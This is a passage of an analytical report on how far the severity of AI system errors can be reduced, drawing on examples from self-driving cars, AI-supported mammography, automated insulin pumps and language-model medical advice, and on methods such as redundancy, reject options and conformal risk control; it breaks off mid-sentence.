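Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes are often milder than crashes at intersections or with pedestrians. Waymo could therefore have a lower share of serious crashes just because it prevents the worst types, without making any individual crash less severe. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

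Airbag deployments are another measure of severity, because airbags deploy in harder impacts whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as its injury crashes. For every 100 injury crashes, there were about 44 airbag crashes for Waymo and 43 for the human benchmark, so by this measure Waymo's crashes were no milder than those of human drivers. This result depends on the correction for unreported injuries, without which the human figure would be 63, but it is based on about 80 Waymo crashes instead of three.

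In the IIHS study, injury crashes also fell more (81%) than all crashes (68%). A Waymo crash was about 59% as likely to cause injury as a human driver's crash, but this figure is based on 14 injury crashes and leaves out seven crashes whose outcome was unclear. Counting all unclear cases as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, raises the figure to about 78%.

Much of the rest could be due to empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and 81% of these damaged only property. The figure was 55% for Waymos with passengers and 58% for human drivers, so crashes of Waymos with passengers were no less likely to injure someone than crashes of human drivers. This suggests that Waymo's lower injury share comes from having fewer people to injure, although the comparison includes only 33 crashes with passengers.

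An empty car reduces the harm from a crash, although Teoh and colleagues point out that more robotaxis could also mean more traffic. A company can also reduce severity by limiting its cars' operating domain to slow roads, though their record there can't establish how well they would do on faster ones. In Teoh and colleagues' study, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They lacked the mileage data to adjust for this difference.

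The crash record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but weak evidence that their typical crash is milder. It doesn't measure how severe the outcome is when the car makes an error, because it omits errors that don't lead to a crash, such as detecting a pedestrian a moment late, and includes many crashes that didn't begin with an error by the car. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five.

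When a radar detects half of the pedestrians a camera misses, the average harm per camera error halves, but the crashes that still happen are just as severe. Crash records alone would show fewer crashes of the same severity, which might seem to support the claim that severity is fixed.

### Planning a path with severity in mind

Self-driving cars use a motion planner, a program that chooses the car's path and speed several seconds ahead. A planner that considers only the probability of a collision can choose badly. Suppose braking in a straight line leaves a 20% chance of a collision at 10 mph, while swerving leaves a 10% chance of one at 30 mph. If severity is proportional to the square of the speed, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10² = 20 for braking and 0.1 × 30² = 90 for swerving. Braking is therefore safer, even though it is more likely to end in a collision.

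Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, provide a way to do this calculation for vehicles of realistic shape. They define the risk at a given moment as

R = ∫ s(θ, v₁, v₂) · p(z) dz.

Here z describes where the other vehicle is relative to the car, which way it points and how fast it moves. The car can only estimate these with some uncertainty, which the probability density p(z) describes. The severity s depends on the angle θ between the vehicles and on their speeds, v₁ for the car and v₂ for the other vehicle. The integral covers every z for which the two vehicles would overlap.

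Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that if the severity s is constant, only the probability of a collision remains to be calculated. A planner then assigns the same risk to a glancing blow as to an equally likely head-on crash.

To let severity vary, the method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, such as one each for the front, middle and rear. With three circles per vehicle, nine pairs could touch, and each pair has its own severity function. If several pairs overlap, the method averages their severities. The circles cover slightly more than the real vehicle, so the method overestimates the chance of a collision.

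In their example, severity is

s = w × m₁m₂ / (2(m₁ + m₂)) × S,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the vehicles, w is a weight for the parts that touch, and S depends on the type of collision. For two 1,500-kilogram cars travelling at 10 and 8 metres per second, with w set to 1, this gives:

| Collision | S | Severity (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | v₁² + v₂² | 61,500 |
| Car hits the side of the other vehicle | v₁² | 37,500 |
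| Other vehicle hits the side of the car | v₂² | 24,000 |
| Car runs into the back of the other vehicle | v₁² − v₂² | 13,500 |

The order of the severities is sensible, but their sizes are debatable. When two vehicles collide and stay together, the energy they absorb depends on the square of their closing speed. The closing speed is 18 metres per second head-on and 2 from behind, which would give 121,500 and 1,500 joules. The example therefore understates the severity of head-on crashes and overstates that of rear-end crashes, unless the weights correct for this. Engineers can substitute other severity functions without changing the rest of the method.

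Tolksdorf and colleagues tried the method on five simulated encounters. The estimated risk at first contact was a third higher for the head-on collision than for the rear-end one. The calculation ran fast enough on a laptop for real-time planning. These tests show that a planner can take severity into account, but they don't show whether cars using the method injure fewer people.

Energy also has to be turned into injuries at some point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates the chance of injury in each vehicle from its sudden change of speed, using curves fitted to accident data. If g₁ and g₂ are the chances of an injury of a given severity in the two vehicles, and they are independent, the chance of at least one such injury is

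1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

When two vehicles collide, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car collide at a closing speed of 30 mph and stay together, the lighter car's velocity changes by 20 mph and the heavier car's by 10 mph. A planner that minimises harm only to its own passengers could therefore choose collisions that are worse for everyone else.

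Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) address this distribution problem in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Their planner scores each possible path on the risk to every road user, based on the probability of a collision and the estimated harm. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

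These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist an expected harm of 6 and the passengers 1, while another gives each side 4. The first path has the lower total, 7 against 8, but the second is better for the person at greatest risk. Even with accurate severity estimates, someone has to decide how much extra total harm to accept for a fairer distribution.

### Where severity stays out of reach

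A planner can reduce the severity of a collision only if its risk integral includes that collision. A pedestrian the car never detects adds nothing to the integral, so the car hits them at whatever speed it was already going. At 50 mph, the pedestrian's chance of death is more than 80%. Once the car has missed the pedestrian, the claim that severity is fixed is close to true.

Late detection at high speed is not much better. The braking that slowed the Santa Monica car from 17 mph to 6 would slow a car from 50 mph only to √(50² − 253), or about 47 mph. It would remove the same amount of energy, but that is about 10% of the total at 50 mph, compared with 88% at 17 mph. The chance of death would still be around 75%.

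Monfort and Mueller cite similar evidence from ordinary cars. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians was associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer crashes with injuries, but research found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or higher. The percentages are so close that most of the measured benefit seems to come from avoiding crashes. But a count of injuries can't show whether braking turned a fatal injury into a broken leg, so it may miss much of the reduction in severity.

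Some decisions made before a crash affect how badly a pedestrian is hurt, even if the car never detects them. A lower front end makes injuries less severe at most speeds, and driving more slowly where parked cars could hide someone also helps. Engineers can build this caution into the planner by including some probability that a pedestrian is hidden from view. This makes journeys slower, and a car programmed to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle would barely move. An operator can also keep its cars off fast roads with pedestrians, but people will still travel on those roads, often with a human driver who may be more likely to crash.

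## Medicine: how far the severity of a clinical error can be changed

The harm from a medical error depends on how soon somebody discovers the error and whether they can still undo it. Most medical errors take days or months to do their damage, so someone may notice in time. The fixed-severity claim can still seem more plausible for medicine than for driving, because a car can often brake after it has made a mistake, while a doctor who has missed a tumour can't slow its growth.

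### Why severity looks fixed

When a model misses a cancer, the harm done by each month of delay depends on the type of tumour, its growth rate and the patient's general health, none of which the model's developer controls. Wrong treatment can also be irreversible, as when a surgeon removes a healthy organ or a patient receives radiation they didn't need.

But the disease decides only what a given delay costs, not how long the delay lasts. Let h(t) be the harm if someone discovers a missed diagnosis after a time t, and let g(t) be the probability density of that time. The severity given a missed diagnosis is then

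S = ∫ h(t) · g(t) dt.

The disease and the available treatments determine h. Second readers, follow-up appointments and the gap between screening rounds largely determine g, and a health service can change all three.

How much this helps depends on the shape of h. As a made-up example, suppose the harm is

h(t) = 100 × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where 100 is the loss of any chance of recovery and τ is the time in which about 63% of that chance disappears. Better follow-up then cuts the delay to a third of what it was:

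| | τ | Harm before | Harm after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow disease | 5 years | 33 (found after 24 months) | 12 (after 8 months) | 62% |
| Emergency | 3 hours | 100 (found after 24 hours) | 93 (after 8 hours) | 7% |

The same improvement barely reduces the harm in the emergency. Finding the error within one hour would reduce the harm to 28, but few follow-up systems are that fast.

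Whether doctors can correct an error before it does its full harm depends partly on how they arrange the treatment. After a false alarm at screening, a patient usually has more scans and perhaps a biopsy before anyone operates. Doctors also usually spread radiotherapy over many sessions. If a planning error adds the same excess dose to each of 25 sessions and a physicist finds it after the second, the patient has received 8% of the excess, whereas a patient treated in a single session would have received all of it.

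### Screening: the MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography in Sweden. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

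Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI tool gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial team's own announcement, reports a 44% reduction in reading work. That implies roughly 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so most women in the AI group had no second human reader.

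| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| of which invasive | 75 (91%) | 89 (96%) |
| of which large (generally over 2 cm) | 38 (46%) | 48 (52%) |
| of which aggressive subtypes | 43 (52%) | 59 (63%) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The aggressive subtypes here are all those other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly.

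The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial can't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

Sensitivity still rose by a statistically significant amount, mainly because radiologists found more cancers at screening. If the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were 19.5% of its total, radiologists found about 338 at screening. The same calculation gives about 262 in the standard group. With AI support, radiologists therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Without AI support, most of the extra ones would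 probably have come to light more than two years later, or never.

An expert panel is more hopeful in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel thinks suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble). This is plausible, but many overdiagnosed cancers would also be small and confined to the breast. Later screening rounds would be a better test, because if AI finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in those rounds.

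The interval cancers in the AI group were somewhat milder than those in the control group. Of the 82, 43 were aggressive and 38 were large, compared with about 52 and 42 if AI had changed only the number of interval cancers. These differences could easily be due to chance, since a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.14 for aggressive cancers and 0.5 for large ones. Gommers and colleagues present the counts only as a description. MASAI is therefore good evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening, but weak evidence that it reduces the number or severity of interval cancers.

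Even if the difference in the mix of cancers is real, it may only mean that AI is better at spotting aggressive ones, not that any missed cancer is less harmful. The trial also measured tumour size and type, not deaths.

Many interval cancers aren't reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If the share in Sweden was similar, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were visible at screening. A more accurate reader could have caught those, but the others had either not started to grow or didn't show up on the image.

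A health service can still limit the harm from missing either kind of cancer by screening more often. If a woman attends every round, a slow cancer missed at one round can be caught at the next, so halving the gap between rounds halves the longest delay that one miss can cause, without any change to the model. More frequent screening also produces more false alarms. At a specificity of 98.5%, each extra round recalls about 15 of every 1,000 healthy women. A shorter gap helps less with fast-growing cancers, which may spread within a few months.

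### Insulin pumps: limiting each dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin, a program that predicts glucose levels, and a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness, seizures or death within hours, while too little lets glucose rise and can eventually cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Eating sugar counteracts insulin, but nobody can remove it from the body, so designers limit what the program can do based on any one prediction.

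Control-IQ, a program for insulin pumps made by the American company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to Tandem's summary of the latest version, which the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the product, the pump begins to cut its steady background insulin when it predicts glucose at or below the target range. According to diaTribe, a diabetes website, the pump stops background insulin if it predicts less than 70 mg/dL, the bottom of the healthy range. If it predicts more than 180 mg/dL, it can give a correction dose, but only about 60% of a full one and at most once an hour.

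Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and their true level is heading for 140 while the pump predicts 200. A full correction to 110 would take 1.8 units and bring them to 50, which is dangerously low. Limiting the dose to 60% of that gives about 1.1 units and brings them to 86, which is safe. But if the pump predicts 300, the 60% dose is about 2.3 units, which would bring them to 26 and could kill them. The limit is a percentage of the calculated dose, so the dose still grows with the error. Protection against a large error has to come from the next sensor readings, which can make the pump stop its background insulin and warn the user to eat.

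Other limits apply when the program has no sensor readings. Omnipod 5, a competing system, recalculates its dose every five minutes. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, if it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the background insulin that the user or their doctor programmed. A prediction based on old data therefore can't keep raising the dose.

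Stopping insulin for too long is also dangerous, so some designers limit the pause. Basal-IQ, an earlier Tandem program, suspends insulin when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, the program resumes delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute window, even if the sensor readings still meet the conditions for suspension.

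In the main study of Omnipod 5, 240 people used the system for about three months. Three had severe low glucose, meaning they needed another person's help, and one had ketoacidosis. The investigators judged that the device had not caused the low-glucose events but was possibly related to the ketoacidosis. Three low-glucose events in about 60 person-years is a rate of 5 per 100 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15. The FDA concluded that the study was too small to compare rates of severe events and ordered another study after the product went on sale.

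The time people spent at extreme glucose levels is a more precise measure. The average share of the day that children spent at or above 300 mg/dL fell from 8.5% to 3.5%. The median share below 54 mg/dL stayed very small, though it rose from 0.10% to 0.23%. The study had no separate control group, so the comparison is with two weeks of the same people's usual treatment. The results still suggest that the system made severe highs rarer without making dangerous lows much more common.

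A Tandem study has similar limits. In it, 179 people used Control-IQ with a faster insulin for 13 weeks, and severe low glucose and ketoacidosis were both rarer than in a national patient registry, according to the FDA's summary (2025). But all 179 were already experienced with the system, and people in the registry may not have managed their diabetes as well. Neither study can separate the effect of the dose limits from the effect of better predictions.

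### When a limit fails

In November 2026, Tandem recalled some of its Mobi insulin pumps because of a fault in a safeguard. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the flow of insulin. They then stopped delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem and no deaths.

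The fault was in detecting blockages, not predicting glucose, but it shows what can go wrong with a rule that stops treatment whenever a problem is suspected. A short pause does little harm unless the user sleeps through the alarm, in which case they may go without insulin for hours. Basal-IQ's two-hour limit addresses this for glucose-based pauses, but a pump can't safely apply the same limit to a blockage, because restarting won't deliver the insulin if the blockage is real.

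A limit can also fail because the program has the wrong input. In a smaller recall, of 63 pumps, one version of Tandem's software miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in the sensor data when the level at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) warns that the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, and that either error could have severe results. Tandem told users to turn off automatic control and go back to their programmed doses.

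Going back to programmed doses isn't always safe either. The FDA published a record about the iLet, a pump made by Beta Bionics, after a March 2026 correction. With some versions of its software, sensor readings could be delayed, and the pump could then switch to a mode that delivered only background insulin and the meal doses the user asked for. This mode resembles Omnipod 5's fallback. But the pump no longer reduced or suspended insulin when glucose was low, so the FDA lists severe low glucose among the risks, along with severe high glucose.

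Fallbacks also vary in how long they can last. Control-IQ returns to manual control after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators. The iLet has no manual mode, and after 72 hours on finger-prick readings it can't deliver insulin until the sensor reconnects.

Dose limits make many wrong predictions nearly harmless, which contradicts the claim that severity is fixed. They work less well than a weak motor or a low voltage because no insulin dose is harmless in every situation. As in the Cruise collision, the safe response depends on which failure has occurred.

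### Language models: errors of omission

A language model that gives medical advice causes harm through what it tells a doctor or patient, or leaves out, so there is no dose to limit. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how severe these errors could be. The researchers started with 100 real questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists, altered so that nobody could identify the patients. They then made ten variants of each case by adding details that shouldn't change the advice.

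For each case, Wu and colleagues listed plausible actions for a doctor, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 options. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the option out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that doing it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 meant moderate harm, 7 and 3 meant mild harm, and 4 to 6 meant uncertain. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

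They then used language models to match each AI system's written advice to the options. These language models agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

Twenty language models and four AI tools that search medical literature before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than that of any system. A reject option, which lets a system decline to answer, is therefore not a safe fail for this kind of question unless somebody else answers it soon.

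Wu and colleagues list several reasons to be cautious about the rates. Their automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. Their overall score also gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. They chose that ratio because it gave a stable ranking of the models, not because they had measured how much worse severe errors are.

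The severity grades also describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete. They are closer to the hazard ratings that car engineers assign before accounting for safeguards than to severity given an error. An omitted blood test may do no harm if the doctor orders it anyway, or if the patient returns a week later with the same symptoms.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions were the larger problem. It scored answers from six language models separately for harm from what they recommended and from what they left out, with higher scores for worse harm. Across 785 scores, the models' average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28. Their average scores for harmful recommendations were below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. Llama 4 did worst, with an omission score of 2 or more on 97.7% of its answers, compared with 16.7% for Mistral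 Large.

A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus gave these scores, and Claude Opus also had the lowest omission score. It may have favoured answers like its own, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the general pattern. In the researchers' preregistered analysis, five of the six models passed the test for omission harm, and GPT-5.2 narrowly failed.

Other studies give only a rate of unsafe answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who found that four older chatbots answered 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions unsafely. That range looks similar to Wu and colleagues', but patients' questions are different from doctors', and an unsafe answer isn't necessarily one that could cause severe harm.

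### Finding an omission in time

Omissions are often easier to undo than wrong treatments but harder to notice. A doctor can order a forgotten test a week later, but only if something reminds them of it. A harmful recommendation appears on the screen, so a doctor or pharmacist has a chance to question it before the patient takes the drug.

In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug, and her next dose was two weeks away. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and close monitoring, while GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and consulting her cancer specialist. Anyone who spots the mistake in Gemini's answer during those two weeks can prevent all of the harm. Once the infusion starts, a second reaction could threaten her life before anyone can do much about it.

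A second AI model can act as the reviewer. Wu and colleagues tried several arrangements in which one model checked or combined the work of others, and these improved the advice only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single model reviewing its own answer, presumably because different companies' models make different mistakes.

In a randomised study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Their plans were better with AI, but they often left out good suggestions that the model had made. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own. A doctor's review therefore corrects some omissions and introduces others. Doctors may also rely too heavily on a model that is usually right.

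Both the benchmark and the doctors' study used outpatient cases that were puzzling but seldom urgent. Follow-up has the best chance of working in such cases, so the results can't be applied to an emergency department.

### Emergencies

Most strokes occur when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue beyond it starts to die within minutes. Doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and a patient can go from feverish to critically ill within hours. If either patient goes home because a model missed the condition, the family may discover the mistake the next morning, when it is too late for a full recovery.

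This is the strongest medical case for the fixed-severity claim. Unless someone notices the error within the first few hours, the disease alone determines the harm, and the only way to reduce it is to avoid the error. A follow-up appointment or a second reading of the scan the next day comes too late to help.

Even here, much depends on how the hospital uses the model. Some software only moves urgent brain scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. A stroke it misses stays in the queue, so the harm comes from the wait. On the made-up emergency curve above, a 30-minute wait loses 15 points out of 100, and an eight-hour wait loses 93. Keeping the queue short therefore makes the model's errors less severe. If a hospital instead has radiologists read only the scans the model flags, to save money, the errors become much more severe even with the same model.

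New treatments can also change the curve. Surgeons can now remove the clot, which can help some patients up to 24 hours after the stroke began, if scans show brain tissue that is still alive. For these patients, an error discovered after ten hours can still be worth correcting, though it would once have been beyond repair. But patients treated early still get most of the benefit.

The claim is close to true for emergencies where nobody else will check in time, and for irreversible treatments given all at once. It is partly true for fast-growing cancers, which may spread before the next screening round. It is mostly false for slow-growing cancers with regular screening, for insulin doses that a pump delivers in small steps, and for advice that a doctor has days to reconsider. Vonderhaar and colleagues' example of an untreated illness could belong to any of these groups, depending on the illness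 and who else is looking for it.

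## How the probability of harm is lowered

When a car at 50 mph hasn't detected a pedestrian, or a stroke patient goes home because of a missed diagnosis, nobody can do much to reduce the severity of the harm. The best hope is to make such events rare. A more accurate model is one way to do this, but the model's error rate is only one of several probabilities that determine how often people get hurt.

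### The chain from situation to harm

A model's mistake hurts someone only if a dangerous situation arises, the model errs in it, nobody catches the error, and harm follows. Here are made-up figures for one trip in a self-driving car with a safety driver, who watches the road and can brake:

| Step | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The situation arises | A pedestrian steps in front of the car | 1/100 |
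| The model errs | It misses the pedestrian | 1/1,000 |
| Nobody catches the error | The safety driver doesn't brake | 1/10 |
| Harm follows | The car injures the pedestrian | 1/2 |

The probability of harm is the product:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5 in 10 million.

Halving any of these probabilities halves the probability of harm. If a detector already finds 999 pedestrians in 1,000, helping the safety driver catch 95% of its errors instead of 90% may be cheaper than halving the number it misses. So even if severity were fixed, engineers shouldn't necessarily concentrate on the model.

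In the notation of ISO 14971, P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. If the hazardous situation begins when the safety driver fails to brake, P1 is 1 in a million and P2 is 1/2. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, start the hazardous situation earlier, at the model's false positive or false negative. By that definition, P1 in this example is 1 in 100,000 and P2 is 1/20. The product is 1 in 2 million either way, as long as the safety driver's chance of failing to brake is included in only one of the two probabilities.

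The ISO 14971 guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards calculates P1 in the same way for its example of a bare wire. It multiplies the probabilities that the insulation cracks (1/100), that it falls off (1/10), that the user turns the device on (1/10) and that the user removes the cover (1/10), to get 1/100,000. If a manufacturer can estimate only one of P1 and P2, the guidance suggests setting the other to 1, which is cautious.

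The guidance assumes that these events are independent. If they are not, each probability must be calculated given that the earlier steps have happened. A safety driver may overlook one pedestrian in ten overall but half of those the model misses, because people and cameras both struggle with dark clothing at night. The probability that nobody catches the error is then 1/2 instead of 1/10, and the probability of harm is 25 in 10 million, five times as high.

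The Johns Hopkins mammography figures show a gap of about this size. Radiologists missed 18 of the 205 cancers, or 9%. If their misses had been unrelated to the tool's, they would have missed one or two of the 17 cancers that it rated low risk, but they missed eight. The extra misses could have occurred because some cancers are hard for anyone to see, or because the radiologists saw the tool's low ratings and trusted them. The figures can't separate these two explanations.

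### Avoiding the situation

A developer can make dangerous situations rarer by restricting the operating domain. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that works only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The system needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions, and a detector that relies on a camera and a trained model will also make mistakes. If a car meets fog on one trip in 100 and fails to recognise it one time in 20, it will drive in fog on one trip in 2,000. A dirty lens could also cause the system to miss both the fog and a pedestrian.

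Engineers can make the fog detector more sensitive, but it will then keep the car from driving on some clear days. A restricted domain still contains surprises, such as a new type of vehicle. The National Academies recommend a separate detector for unfamiliar objects, but note that it can fail too. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not detect what is unusual about a new object.

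### Covering the cases in the training data

Developers can make errors rarer in the remaining situations by looking for gaps in the training data. Vonderhaar and colleagues do this with an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain and how they relate. Theirs divides emergency vehicles into six categories, including fire vehicles, police vehicles and tow trucks. A second ontology lists image conditions such as blur, fog and darkness. Once people have labelled the images with these terms, a database query can count the images of each kind.

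Vonderhaar and colleagues trained the same type of detector on three sets of 504 images: one with every category, one without tow trucks and one without fog. In a special test, the detector trained on the full set identified 15 of 16 tow trucks, and the one trained without tow trucks identified none. On foggy images, the detector trained on the full set gave 10 correct answers out of 15, and the one trained without fog gave 6.

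The tow-truck result is clear but unsurprising, since a detector can hardly learn a label that is missing from its training images. The fog result is weaker, because the full set had only 20 foggy images, compared with 84 of tow trucks, and a difference of four images could be due to chance. All three detectors performed poorly overall. The one trained on the full set found 59% of the vehicles, and only 41% of its detections were correct. Vonderhaar and colleagues blame the small number of images. The experiment shows that their check can find a gap that matters, but it doesn't show that a detector is safe if its data pass.

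An average error rate can hide a model's failure on rare cases. If tow trucks are 1% of the emergency vehicles a car meets, missing all of them adds at most one percentage point to the overall miss rate. But whenever a tow truck is blocking the lane, the chance of an error is close to 1. The National Academies therefore recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm.

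A complete list of categories doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right features. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues look for problems earlier by applying failure mode and effects analysis to 11 steps in building a model, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. For example, slow data collection can leave a model with images from the wrong season, so they suggest that each data request specify the season, place and weather.

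### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy gives a system a second chance to notice what one part has missed. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. To allow for causes that affect both, reliability engineers often use a number β, the share of each part's failures that hit both parts at once. If each part fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

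βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If two safeguards each fail with probability p = 1/1,000, and a fraction β = 5% of each one's failures come from shared causes, both fail together in about 51 cases in a million. That is about 50 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and the shared causes account for nearly all the joint failures.

Shared causes of failure are common in machine learning because models trained on the same data have the same gaps. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three types of neural network for outlining liver tumours. On scans from another dataset, the three networks failed on the same cases, and tumour size mattered more than the type of network. Running all three and comparing their answers would probably catch few of these failures.

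Sensors that work in different ways share fewer causes of failure. Darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a radar. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using one sensor to fill gaps when another's data are lost in transmission. But if either sensor can trigger the brakes, their false alarms add up. Two sensors that each cause one needless stop in 1,000 trips will together cause almost two in the same number of trips.

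### The reject option

A model with a reject option answers only when it is confident enough and passes the other cases to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction and describe it with two numbers: coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk as well. Results from 2026 show how much the trade-off varies:

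| Task | Coverage | Failure rate if the model answers everything | Failure rate among the cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying brain tumours | 98.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Outlining liver tumours (complete failures only) | 70% | 28.8% | 7.2% |
| Classifying images of the digestive tract | 25% | 31.7% | 14.8% |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the model declined 18 of 1,000 images, including 12 of the 34 it had misclassified. It made the other 22 errors confidently, so the reject option did not catch them. Doctors still have to read the declined images, and if they also misread 12 of the 18, there would still be 34 errors. Patients as a group benefit only if doctors correctly classify more than six of those 18, the number the model got right.

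The digestive-tract figures, from *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, show that selective risk can hide which errors remain. When the model answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the normal ones but missed 39% of the abnormal ones. A patient with a tumour therefore could not rely on a confident all-clear from this model.

Varshney explains that a model's confidence can be misleading. Many models are least confident near the boundary between two categories, where the training examples are mixed, but can be highly confident far from it, even where there are no training examples. Varshney therefore recommends that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, regardless of the model's confidence.

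Verboom and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of a reject option on 41,469 Dutch breast screening mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI decided whether to recall a woman only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. HealthManagement's *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists had to read 61.9% of the mammograms, and that rates of cancer detection and recall were similar to those with two radiologists reading everything. Healthcare in Europe shows one cancer that radiologists found at screening but the AI would have missed.

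The study was a simulation on old mammograms, so it didn't affect any woman's care. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, a researcher says "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in *Nature Medicine* in which radiologists didn't read the two-thirds of mammograms that an AI had classified as low risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate by almost as much. These figures can't show how many cancers were in the unread mammograms, because those cancers are found only later.

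### Conformal risk control

A developer can choose the confidence threshold by trial and error, but this gives no guarantee about new cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides a method that does, under certain conditions. The developer chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that the model fails to outline, and a limit α on its average. The model also needs a setting λ that makes it more cautious, for example by outlining a larger area. The developer then tests the model on n labelled cases, called calibration cases, and picks the least cautious λ for which

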